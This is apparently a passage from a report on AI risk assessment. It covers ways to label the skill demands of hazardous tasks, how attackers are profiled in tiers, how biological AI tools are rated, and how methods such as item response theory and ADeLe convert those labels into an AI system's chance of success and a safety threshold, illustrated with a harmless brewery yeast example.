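Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, or that they publish where it is hard to find. A brewer might know, for example, that one supplier's malt always needs extra time. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience, such as the feel of pouring yeast without splashing. Communal tacit knowledge is knowledge shared by people who work together, such as the habits that let a night shift take over a half-finished batch. The types can overlap, since a team's shared practices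 may consist of unwritten judgements or bodily skills. Two careful raters could therefore label the same task differently without either being wrong.

Jia and colleagues accept that these distinctions explain why some knowledge is hard to transfer, but they consider them less useful for judging danger. A person may pick up a bodily skill in a few days, while an expert's subtlest judgement may take years to acquire and turn out to be unnecessary. They therefore grade know-how by how long a person needs to learn it:

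| Grade | What the person can do | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Perform separate hand skills with clear signs of success, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Workflow execution | Finish a protocol in order and on time, without missing steps | Weeks to months |
| Common failure recognition | Spot known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
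| Protocol optimisation | Adjust a protocol for different equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years |
| Troubleshooting novel failures | Diagnose failures that no documentation covers | Years |

The times are the judgement of a team with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. As evidence that ordinary people can learn basic skills, the team notes that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. These figures show that many people learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence of how long it takes to learn alone, because most of those students had teachers and equipment. The estimate of "weeks without" supervision therefore has weaker support than the estimate for supervised learning, although it matters most for a lone attacker.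 Trials are needed to test whether missing know-how actually stops novices.

The scale also ranks skills by how hard they are for people, and the order may be different for AI. Zhang describes a test of biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI ran before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025. The best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. So AI was already close to experts on written questions about skills resembling the top grades of the scale, although a language model without a robot could not do the pipetting at the bottom.

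A grade that indicates a long learning time gives an assessor reason to expect a serious obstacle for someone working without AI, but it also marks where AI help could make the largest difference. If a novice can learn a manual technique in two weeks, even perfect advice would save less than two weeks, because the novice would still need some practice. But if diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, a model that does it well could save years.

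### Ratings of biological software

Many AI systems used in biology are specialised programs rather than chatbots. They design proteins or predict the properties of microbes, for instance, and assessors have begun to rate the programs themselves. RAND, a policy research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 state-of-the-art tools in a Global Risk Index, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They labelled 13 tools "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action.

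Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index* how the team arrived at the colours. The team defined eight categories of software, from protein engineering to planning and automating experiments, and searched for tools in each. It found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57 at the frontier. It then rated each of the 57 on misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into a composite score. It also mapped the tools to stages of the risk chain.

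The team fully rated only the finalists, which it chose because they were the most advanced tools. Nearly one in four finalists were rated red, but the share of dangerous tools among all biological AI software may differ. The composite score also combines what a tool can do with how easily people can get it, so two tools could reach similar scores for different reasons, one because it is powerful and the other because it is mature and free to download. Over 60% of the red tools are open source, so their developers can't recall them.

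Outsiders have little chance to check the ratings. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which finalists the team assessed. The secrecy is understandable, as it is for the bacterial task list, but it means a developer can't compare its own program with one known to be rated red to see where the boundary lies.

RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings current. A language model would screen technical descriptions of new tools, and experts would review the tools it ranked as priorities. This could make frequent updates practical, but the experts might never see a dangerous tool with an unremarkable description unless they also checked a random sample of the rest. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools. In February 2026 it published a separate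 report, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*.

A software tool's colour rating doesn't show who can use it. In a study of AI agents that work with biological tools, RAND observes that most such tools need specialist expertise to operate. It warns that agents based on language models may erode this barrier by operating the software for people who couldn't do so themselves. The study tested seven frontier agents, first on whether they could choose a suitable tool for a given task. If agents become reliable at this, an amber tool that only specialists could use last year may deserve more attention, even though the tool hasn't changed. Zakaria similarly warns that technical complexity doesn't make these tools safe, and that the risk changes once people connect them to general-purpose AI.

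### Tiers of attacker

How much a tool or piece of advice helps depends on who receives it. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026 and found that they describe the attacker in very different ways. In biology and chemistry, G42 refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a physicist who has never grown a culture would qualify. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. Two developers could therefore both report that their models give novices no meaningful help but mean quite different things by "novice".

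Zhang's tiers make such assumptions explicit, because an evaluator has to choose one for each of the six attributes. All but infrastructure, which has four tiers, have five:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Third tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through an ordinary interface | Builds tools and workflows around models | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
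| Prior domain knowledge | None of relevance | Some specific expertise; can plan an approach | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 100 or more, with formal knowledge management |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Purpose-built facilities under the actor's control | Large facilities that can run for long periods |
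| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | A week to a month | More than six months |

Zhang intends evaluators to fill in this profile before they test a model, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. The profile then affects the test's design. For example, if the imagined attacker has a day and $1,000, it makes little sense to give the testers six months and a custom-built agent.

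Some developers' descriptions of attackers fit these tiers well. Magic, for example, imagines a talented attacker at the level of a computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing. Three months falls in the fourth tier for time, and $1 million is on the border between the third and fourth tiers for money. A description such as "well-resourced" could fit several tiers, so the developer would have to decide which one it meant.

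The tiers come from Zhang's reading of earlier research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The organisational tiers are among the best supported, because they build on a typology that a terrorism researcher applied to 254 cases. The knowledge tiers combine a general model of how people progress from novice to expert with Collins's types of tacit knowledge. The boundaries for money and time are round numbers that make the profile easy to fill in. An attacker with $49,000 is not much weaker than one with $51,000.

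Six attributes give 12,500 possible profiles, far more than anyone could test, so evaluators still have to decide which attackers are plausible. Zhang suggests that a small cell of homegrown extremists might have little money or infrastructure but a lot of domain knowledge and time, and cites Ackerman and colleagues in support. But Ackerman and colleagues expect such a cell to choose a less sophisticated agent and ask a model basic questions, which sounds more like a low level of knowledge. Standard tiers help evaluators see this disagreement, though evaluators can't settle it with the tiers alone.

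They also help in interpreting the learning times that Jia and colleagues propose. Someone with a month to spare could learn manual techniques, even alone, but probably not how to adapt a protocol to new equipment. Someone with several years could learn most of the skills on the scale. A requirement of "weeks to months" can therefore stop one attacker but only delay another, so a learning-time label is of little use unless the assessor states how much time the attacker has.

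The two schemes match less well in how they classify knowledge. Zhang's fourth tier describes someone who can both carry out the work and troubleshoot it independently, while Jia and colleagues separate these abilities by years of training. An AI model might troubleshoot for a person who has only the hand skills, a combination that a single tier can't describe.

### Stages of a cyberattack

In cybersecurity, analysts could build their lists from past attacks. Zhang summarises two of the best known. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Defenders use it to decide where to interrupt an attack. ATT&CK, a knowledge base from the research organisation MITRE, catalogues attackers' tactics from incident data, a form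 of evidence that the bacterial task list lacks.

Zhang objects that both frameworks describe what attackers have done, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model has to think about people who haven't acted yet. The objection seems right for the choice of attacker, but it may matter less for the stages. An intruder with a much better model still has to find a way in and do something once inside, even if the work takes minutes instead of weeks.

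Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities rates the stages of an attack for bottlenecks that AI could ease, so that evaluators can concentrate on the stages where help would matter most. Those stages may differ from the ones AI performs best. Suppose an intrusion takes a skilled person 100 hours, including 60 to find a flaw and 5 to write a convincing email. A model that writes the email ten times faster saves 4.5 hours, while a model that only halves the time needed to find the flaw saves 30 hours.

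A rating of this kind combines a demand label (how long a stage takes a person without AI) with a feasibility label (how much AI could shorten it). After OpenAI's judgement of Astra in September 2026, an assessor would have to redo the feasibility label in any 2025 rating for finding flaws, but could probably keep much of the demand label. Recording the two labels separately would make the update easier.

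Cybersecurity also has its own tiers of attacker. Zhang describes a five-tier scale that RAND researchers devised to assess the threat of someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The scale runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier is a single professional with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Because each tier combines skill, money and time, it is easier to use than a profile with six entries but harder to apply to someone who has plenty of money but little skill.

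### From these labels to perception, manipulation and social skill

The schemes would label the yeast transfer differently. An expert labeling it in the style of the bacterial schema would call it a technical task in production that is essential only if the brewery grows its own yeast. Jia and colleagues would call it a manual technique that someone can learn in days or weeks. Zhang's tiers would describe the person doing the transfer, and the Global Risk Index would not apply because no software is involved. None of these labels is the same as "high manipulation", though "manual technique" is close.

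The table below maps the existing labels to the three skills. The mapping is an interpretation of the published definitions and is not part of the original schemes.

| Existing label | Perception | Manipulation | Social skill | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tacit knowledge | Varies | Little | Little | Unwritten facts and judgement |
| Somatic tacit knowledge | Some, often by touch | High | None | Practice |
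| Communal tacit knowledge | Little | Varies | High | Shared routines and records |
| Manual techniques | Some | High | None | Few |
| Workflow execution | Some | Some | Little | Planning and concentration |
| Common failure recognition | High | Little | None | Knowing the documented fix |
| Protocol optimisation | Some | Some | Little | Experimental reasoning |
| Troubleshooting novel failures | Some | Little | Little | Reasoning, which is most of the work |
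| Technical task in the bacterial schema | Varies | Varies | Little | Biological knowledge |
| Operational task in the bacterial schema | Little | Little | Varies | Planning |
| Attacker's organisational tier | None | None | High | Number of people and hierarchy |
| Colour in the Global Risk Index | None | None | None | Capability and availability of the software |
| Finding and exploiting a software flaw | None | None | None | Technical knowledge and reasoning |
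| Deceiving a person to gain access | Little | None | High | Knowledge of the target |

The clearest matches are somatic knowledge with manipulation, recognising a visible failure with perception, and communal knowledge and deception with social skill. Even these need some care. Somatic knowledge is partly perceptual, because a brewer pouring from a heavy flask feels its weight change and adjusts. A camera wouldn't give a robot that information. A visible failure is also easier to recognise in a photograph than in the room, because the photographer had already noticed something worth showing. A chatbot that reads such photographs well can help a novice who suspects a problem, but not one who hasn't noticed anything wrong.

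Social skill covers both coordinating with allies and persuading or deceiving outsiders, two abilities that may have little to do with each other. Communal knowledge depends on working with the same colleagues for a long time, while deception may take only a single email to a stranger. An AI system could be very good at writing that email yet have no role in a team. If an assessor labels both tasks "high social skill" and compares them with one level in the capability profile, at least one of the two predictions is likely to be wrong. Separate labels for the two abilities would avoid this.

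The amounts in the table are rough, but learning times can't replace them. A technique that people learn in days may still require a high level of manipulation, because most adults, unlike robots, begin with well-trained hands. Rating it "low manipulation" because people learn it quickly would repeat the mistake of assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines.

The mapping fails most seriously where a task demands almost none of the three skills. Cyber tasks score near zero on perception and manipulation, because reading code doesn't count as sensing a physical scene. Almost every cyber task except deceiving people would therefore get three labels at or near zero. An assessor who predicts that AI can do a task whenever its capabilities meet the demands would then predict that *any* model can do these tasks. The prediction would be the same whether the task was guessing a weak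 password or breaking into a well-defended network, and whether the model was a chatbot from 2023 or Astra.

Biology has a milder version of this problem. Judged by the three skills alone, diagnosing a novel failure would look easier than pipetting, although Jia and colleagues estimate that diagnosis takes people years to learn. A fourth label for reasoning and technical knowledge would correct both errors. Assessors would have examples to start from, since the economists' original list of bottlenecks included creative intelligence and the OECD has scales for problem solving and for knowledge. They would need to define the label's levels by the difficulty of the problem, because almost every hazardous task requires some reasoning, and a label that recorded only whether a task required it would again treat them all alike.

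## How labels are turned into a score for an AI system

A label such as "high manipulation" describes a task, but a safety decision also depends on how likely a particular AI system is to complete it. The general method for estimating this has four steps:

1. Experts, or a language model following written rules, rate how much of each skill a task demands.
2. Assessors estimate the system's capability profile on the same scale, using its results on tasks whose demands they know.
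3. They convert the gap between capability and demand into a chance of success.
4. They combine these chances, across the skills that one task requires and then across the tasks in a project.

### From a gap to a chance of success

The third step comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the standard formula:

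*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*c* − *d*)</sup>)

Here *c* is the system's capability, *d* is the task's demand, and *a* is a slope that sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. When capability equals demand, that chance is one half, whatever the slope. So a system at level 3 "meets the demand" of level 3 tasks but still fails half of those it tries.

Away from that point, the slope matters a lot. A system three levels short of a task succeeds 18% of the time if *a* is one half, 4.7% if *a* is 1, and 0.25% if *a* is 2. An assessor who picks the slope for convenience is therefore making a large assumption about the tasks that look out of reach.

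Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also argue that capability alone doesn't predict success, because a system's *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies, matter too. In the formula above, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average. A reckless system takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first, although both may be able to work out the averages. To model this, the team replaced the rising curve with a hill-shaped one, so that success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. In their tests, propensities and capabilities together predicted results better than either did alone.

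According to the paper, a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate people is less likely to succeed at persuading them. For hazardous tasks, assessors should probably estimate capability and tendency separately, because someone may find a way around a model's reluctance without making the model more capable.

### ADeLe, a set of scales for text questions

The most thoroughly tested version of the method is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, about a year after the preprint.

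ADeLe has 18 rubrics, which are written rules for rating a question from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Each rubric comes with three example questions per level. A separate rating, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess.

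OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. Five of the paper's authors rated a sample for comparison and mostly agreed with the model. They typically needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single rubric. At that speed, one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce all the ratings.

To estimate a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. They calculate the share the system answers correctly at each level and fit a falling curve through the results. The ability is, in effect, the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If the test had contained 500 copies of each level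 5 question, the model's average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. This is the main advantage over an ordinary benchmark score, which changes whenever someone adds harder questions.

The profiles also explain results that look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another, although the creators of both benchmarks described them as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were all between 4 and 5. A typical question on the first benchmark demanded levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, while questions on the second demanded levels around 4 and sometimes 5.

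Zhou and colleagues gave a simpler example in the preprint. If a system's abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0), they would predict failure, because the second ability is two levels short. The spare ability on the third scale doesn't make up for that shortfall.

### How well ADeLe predicts success

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and its only input was a question's ratings. The table gives the chance that the predictor ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.50. The results for partial sets of ratings come from the paper's supplement.

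| Ratings given to the predictor | Questions like those in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 for abilities and knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings for abilities and knowledge carry information, since they predict nearly as well as the full set. But a predictor given no information about skills still did much better than guessing. An assessor who finds that skill labels predict test results should therefore check how much of the prediction comes from the length or format of the questions.

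The last column is the most relevant to hazardous work, where assessors want to predict performance on real tasks from results on rather different ones. In that column, the full predictor put about one pair in four in the wrong order. A language model that the team had trained on the text of the questions was about as accurate as the predictor on familiar material, but its accuracy fell further than the predictor's on new tasks and new benchmarks.

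Zhou and colleagues also tried the approach most like an assessor's quick calculation, which uses no trained predictor. They put each gap between ability and demand into the formula with a slope of 1 and averaged the resulting chances. The best of three kinds of average scored 0.757 on familiar questions, compared with 0.84 for the trained predictor. The predicted chances differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 11 percentage points for the simple method and 1 point for the trained predictor. A simple formula can therefore rank tasks usefully, but it estimates probabilities poorly.

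The same level may not be equally difficult on different scales, which is a weakness when comparing skills. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> should be able to answer a question at level *l*, or one in a thousand at level 4. But Zhou and colleagues suggest that level 4 of the social scale may include the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to work out where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. Most schoolchildren pass that test, so level 4 in social understanding seems much easier for people than level 4 in logic.

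Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set out to correct such differences using people's results on school tests and other public tests. They asked a language model to estimate how the whole world population would do on each question, then set the question's level from that estimate:

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of people who would succeed. If the base *B* is 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2. After this correction, AI systems' knowledge stood higher relative to people than their other abilities did. The correction depends on a language model's guesses about people who never took the tests, so it may bring in errors of its own. But without some correction, a gap of one level could mean a small shortfall in one skill and a huge one in another, and the formula would turn both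 into the same chance.

### A method for workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) adapted ADeLe to jobs. The researchers started with 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory and planning, and had two language models rate how much each was demanded by about 19,500 benchmark questions. They dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because many of the demands rose and fell together.

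For these questions, demand and capability share one logarithmic scale. Each extra level multiplies the difficulty by *e*, about 2.7. Subtracting a demand level from a capability level is therefore the same as taking the logarithm of a ratio:

*c* − *d* = log(*θ* / *δ*)

where *θ* is the system's capability and *δ* the question's difficulty, both in ordinary units. The gap then goes into the same kind of formula as before.

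When a question requires several capabilities, Prunty and colleagues combine the gaps with a *soft minimum*:

*z* = *α* − (1/*τ*) log [ (1/*K*) Σ *e*<sup>−*τ*(*c*<sub>k</sub> − *d*<sub>k</sub>)</sup> ]

The sum covers the *K* capabilities that the question requires, *α* is an adjustment shared by all systems, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). *τ* controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *τ* is near zero, the rule takes a plain average of the gaps, and when it is very large, only the worst gap counts.

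The team chose *τ* = 1 after simulating 20 AI systems with known capabilities and checking how well the method recovered them. The average correlation between true and recovered capability levels was 0.79 with plain averaging and 0.84 with *τ* = 1. But each simulation generated the systems' answers with the same rule that the method then assumed when recovering their capabilities. The result therefore shows that capabilities are easier to measure if success follows a soft minimum. The team acknowledges that it doesn't show that real tasks follow this rule.

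The shared scale applies only to the benchmark questions. Rating the demands of every task in a company would take employees too long, so Prunty and colleagues asked them which capabilities mattered most. Each of 410 people in six areas of work chose their five most important activities. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities they considered most essential. The suitability score is the geometric mean of the system's capability scores, weighted by these points. It can be used to rank systems or activities, but it doesn't give the probability that a system will succeed.

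Suppose brewers give manipulation 70 points and perception 30 for transferring yeast, and a system is at level 1 in manipulation and level 3 in perception. Its weighted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 on the logarithmic scale. The result is the same whether the transfer requires manipulation at level 1 or level 4, because the points record only how important manipulation is relative to perception. A company choosing where to try out a chatbot can accept this, since a trial will soon expose a bad choice, but for a hazardous task the main question is how much skill the task requires.

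This shortcut may be unnecessary in hazardous domains. The bacterial task list described earlier has 117 tasks, so each expert would make 351 judgements to rate all of them for three skills, about the same as rating seven of ADeLe's 50-question batches.

### Which of the three skills these methods cover

Neither method covers all three skills. ADeLe covers only text, not robots or systems that process images. It has a scale for reasoning about space and physical interactions, but a system can describe where a flask will roll without being able to see or catch it. Its social scale covers working out what other people believe, want and intend. This is part of persuasion, but a system could understand a supplier's motives and still write an unconvincing email.

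Prunty and colleagues include capabilities for understanding objects and space but leave out the physical abilities found in older lists of job requirements, reasoning that these don't apply to AI. Their method therefore doesn't measure dexterity. Its social scale has the same limitation as ADeLe's because it relies on benchmarks about beliefs, emotions and social norms.

Across the six AI systems profiled, average levels were 4.1 for social cognition and 4.0 for language, but only 1.2 for reasoning about how to use objects and 0.3 for keeping track of them. This fits the common view that chatbots handle people better than objects. However, the averages include several small or dated systems, and the strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was far ahead of the rest in planning.

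An assessor would need another source of levels for perception and manipulation, such as the OECD's scales for vision and robotics. Those scales describe each level but include no curve linking levels to success rates, so the assessor would have to assume that link in the method's third step.

### A worked example with yeast

The brewery example illustrates the whole calculation. All the levels below are invented and are listed in the order perception, manipulation and social skill. The AI system's capability profile is (3, 1, 4), and the slope is 1. A task's chance is the lowest of the chances for the skills it requires.

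| Task | Demands | Chance for each required skill | Chance for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Choose a protocol | (0, 0, 0) | None required | 1 |
| B. Spot contamination in a photograph | (3, 0, 0) | Perception 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C. Transfer the culture cleanly | (2, 4, 0) | Perception 0.73, manipulation 0.047 | 0.047 |
| D. Persuade a facility to lend equipment | (0, 0, 3) | Social skill 0.73 | 0.73 |

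The system's perception is one level above what task C demands, which gives 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup>) = 0.73. Its manipulation is three levels below what the task demands, which gives 1/(1 + *e*<sup>3</sup>) = 0.047.

Task A gets a perfect score only because the calculation leaves out the fourth label suggested earlier, which covers reasoning and technical knowledge. For a hazardous project where the thinking is the hard part, that omission could be the largest error in the calculation.

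Including skills that a task doesn't require can distort the score. If the assessor put manipulation into the formula for task A with a demand of 0, the system's level of 1 would give a chance of 0.73, wrongly implying that poor manipulation makes it harder to choose a protocol. The yeast example avoids this by ignoring skills with zero demand, as Prunty and colleagues do. The simple average that Zhou and colleagues tested includes them, which may be one reason its probabilities were inaccurate.

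### Combining skills within a task

The lowest-chance rule is only one way to combine the two skills in task C. Other rules give very different answers from the same two numbers:

| Rule | Chance of success at task C |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.035 |
| Lowest chance | 0.047 |
| Soft minimum with *τ* = 1 and *α* = 0 | 0.089 |
| Geometric mean | 0.19 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.39 |

Most people would reject 0.39 immediately, because good vision can't make up for poor handling. If a task requires both skills, the chance of completing it can't be higher than the chance of success on the weaker skill. It equals the product of the two chances if the skills fail independently. If their failures overlap as much as possible, so that the system's vision never fails when its handling would have succeeded, it equals the lower of the two chances.

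An average makes sense when one strength can make up for the lack of another. A brewer with a poor memory can keep good notes, and a chatbot that is weak in arithmetic can write a program to do it. Such substitution may be common in text questions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an average between the geometric and ordinary mean ranked questions better than the geometric mean (0.757 compared with 0.738). They suggest that the geometric mean may give too much weight to the one or two worst gaps. Another possible reason is that each question has 18 imperfect ratings, so the worst gap is often just the rating with the largest error. This would be less of a problem with three ratings per task, so the lowest-chance rule seems a reasonable default for physical work.

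### Combining tasks within a project

The mean of the four tasks is

(1 + 0.50 + 0.047 + 0.73) / 4 = 0.57

and the product is

1 × 0.50 × 0.047 × 0.73 = 0.017.

Both calculations are correct. The mean gives the share of tasks the system can be expected to complete, here more than half, which is useful to a brewery manager who wants to save labour because her staff can do the rest. The product gives the chance that every step succeeds, here about 2%, which is what matters in a threat chain if the system works alone and gets one attempt at each step.

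The lowest value, 0.047, is an upper limit on the chain's chance of success, because a chain can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step, however the steps are related. If success at one step makes success at the others more likely, the chain's true chance lies between the product, 0.017, and the lowest value. This is plausible when several steps depend on the same skill. If two tasks both require reading photographs, a system that manages the first will probably manage the second, so multiplying their chances counts the same weakness twice.

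The mean and the product both depend on how finely the work is divided. Adding 16 trivial tasks like A to the brewery's list would raise the mean from 0.57 to 0.91 without bringing anyone closer to a finished culture. The product, by contrast, falls as tasks are added. If a system has a 95% chance of success at each of 117 tasks, the product is only 0.25%. But many of those tasks may be optional or belong to alternative routes, and a person would notice and correct many errors. A tiny product from a long list is therefore weak evidence of safety unless every task on it is essential.

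An assessor should calculate the product for each plausible route through the project, including ways around a difficult task, and focus on the highest result. Suppose sealed flasks reduce the manipulation demand of the transfer from 4 to 1. The chance of success on task C rises from 0.047 to 0.50, and the product for the project rises from 0.017 to 0.18. Alternatively, a newcomer could do the transfer by hand. In the earlier example, newcomers with a chatbot managed it 45% of the time, which would give the project a 0.16 chance of success. Either change makes the project about ten times as likely to succeed, although the AI system is no better.

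### Repeated attempts

So far the system has had only one attempt at each step. A failed transfer may cost the brewery no more than a flask and an hour, so the system could simply try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.047 and 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.62. The product for the whole project rises from 0.017 to 0.23, even if every other task gets only one attempt. Because retries can make an unlikely step more likely than not to succeed, a score for an attacker with plenty of time and materials should include them.

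This figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Failures often share a cause that another attempt won't remove. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the robot's gripper suits the brewery's flasks. If it does, each transfer succeeds 47% of the time, and if it doesn't, every transfer fails. A single attempt still has a 0.047 chance of success, but 20 attempts raise it only to about 0.10. Testing many different robots once each couldn't distinguish this case from the independent one. Testers would have to let the same robot try repeatedly.

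Dependence between attempts can also raise the chance of success. A system that learns from its mistakes gets better with each attempt, so 20 attempts could bring its chance above 0.62. This is most likely when failures come with clear feedback, such as an error message.

Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. If the brewery's system makes 20 transfers, about one of the flasks will be clean. But the system spots contamination only half the time, so it might also pass nine or ten of the contaminated flasks as clean. A flask picked at random from those it passed would be clean about one time in ten. With retries, success therefore depends partly on perception and not only on manipulation. Retrying is often easier in computer security, because an intruder usually knows whether an attempt to get in has worked, and software can repeat the attempt with little effort. But repeated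 failures may alert the defenders, and each attempt then makes the next one harder.

### From a score to a safety threshold

Company safety frameworks mostly set thresholds by describing in words what a model enables someone to do, rather than as skill levels or probabilities. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers and outside specialists, compared the frameworks' requirements for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. It found three common elements: the user is not an expert, the model's help makes success reliable, and the model gives expert-level instruction that leads to a material improvement, meaning one that is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

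An assessor therefore has to choose a calculation that fits the wording of each condition. OpenAI's condition that a model complete a whole cycle without human intervention concerns a chain of tasks, so something like the product of the task scores fits best. Its condition about helping a novice calls for two chains, one for the novice alone and one for the novice with the model.

Improvements on single tasks can multiply along a chain of tasks. In the earlier example, a chatbot raised newcomers' success from 30% to 75% at judging photographs and from 30% to 45% at transferring yeast, which are uplift ratios of 2.5 and 1.5. If the tasks are independent, the chance of managing both rises from 9% to 34%, a ratio of 3.75. A company that set its threshold at a tripling of success and checked each task separately would find the model below the threshold on both, even though the combined uplift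 exceeds it.

A threshold on the mean would hide even more. The yeast system's mean is 0.57. A second system with a 0.57 chance of success at every task would be treated the same, even though it would be about six times as likely to finish the project, with a product of 0.11 instead of 0.017. The mean also rises little when a bottleneck disappears. The sealed flasks make the project ten times as likely to succeed but raise the mean only from 0.57 to 0.68, which would not prompt a company with a threshold of 0.7 to act.

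Gupta and colleagues avoid part of this problem by collecting ratings at two levels. Participants write plans with or without a model's help, and specialists who don't know which group wrote a plan estimate its chance of success at each stage and as a whole. In the overall estimate, they can account for a mistake that would ruin several stages, or for a plan's way to recover. Comparing the overall estimate with the product of the stage estimates would show how much the specialists think the stages depend on each other.

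They then compare the average ratings of the groups, which can hide differences between people. Suppose specialists give each of 100 plans written without a model a 1% chance of success, and the average with a model is 3%. Every plan could have improved to 3%, or 95 could have stayed at 1% while five rose to 41%. The expected number of successes is the same, but in the second case the company would urgently need to know what the five people who wrote those plans had in common, because a real attacker might share it. Gupta and colleagues list reliability as a separate criterion, defined as whether the model's help leads to success across users with a given frequency. To apply it, a company would have to examine the spread of ratings and decide in advance how many successful users are too many.

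## How much raters disagree and what that does to the score

The yeast calculation used labels from one imaginary assessor. Real experts often label the same task differently. If one brewer rates the manipulation demand of the transfer as 4 and another rates it as 2, the same AI system gets two different scores.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of tasks to which two raters give the same label. It misleads when one label is very common, because the raters will then often agree by chance. Suppose two brewers label 20 tasks as demanding high or low manipulation and agree on 18 of them:

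| List of tasks | Both "high" | Both "low" | Disagree | Percentage agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 9 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 0.805 |
| Mostly low | 0 | 18 | 2 | 90% | −0.026 |

On the second list, the brewers never agreed that a particular task was high, so nothing suggests that either of them can recognise one.

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

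α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement to expect if someone had dealt out the same labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random labelling gives about 0. For both lists, *D*<sub>o</sub> is 2/20, or 0.10. To find *D*<sub>e</sub>, imagine putting all 40 labels in a bag and drawing two. With 20 of each label, the two differ 51.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.513 = 0.805. With 2 "high" and 38 "low" labels, they differ only 9.7% of the time, so the brewers disagreed slightly more than chance would predict.

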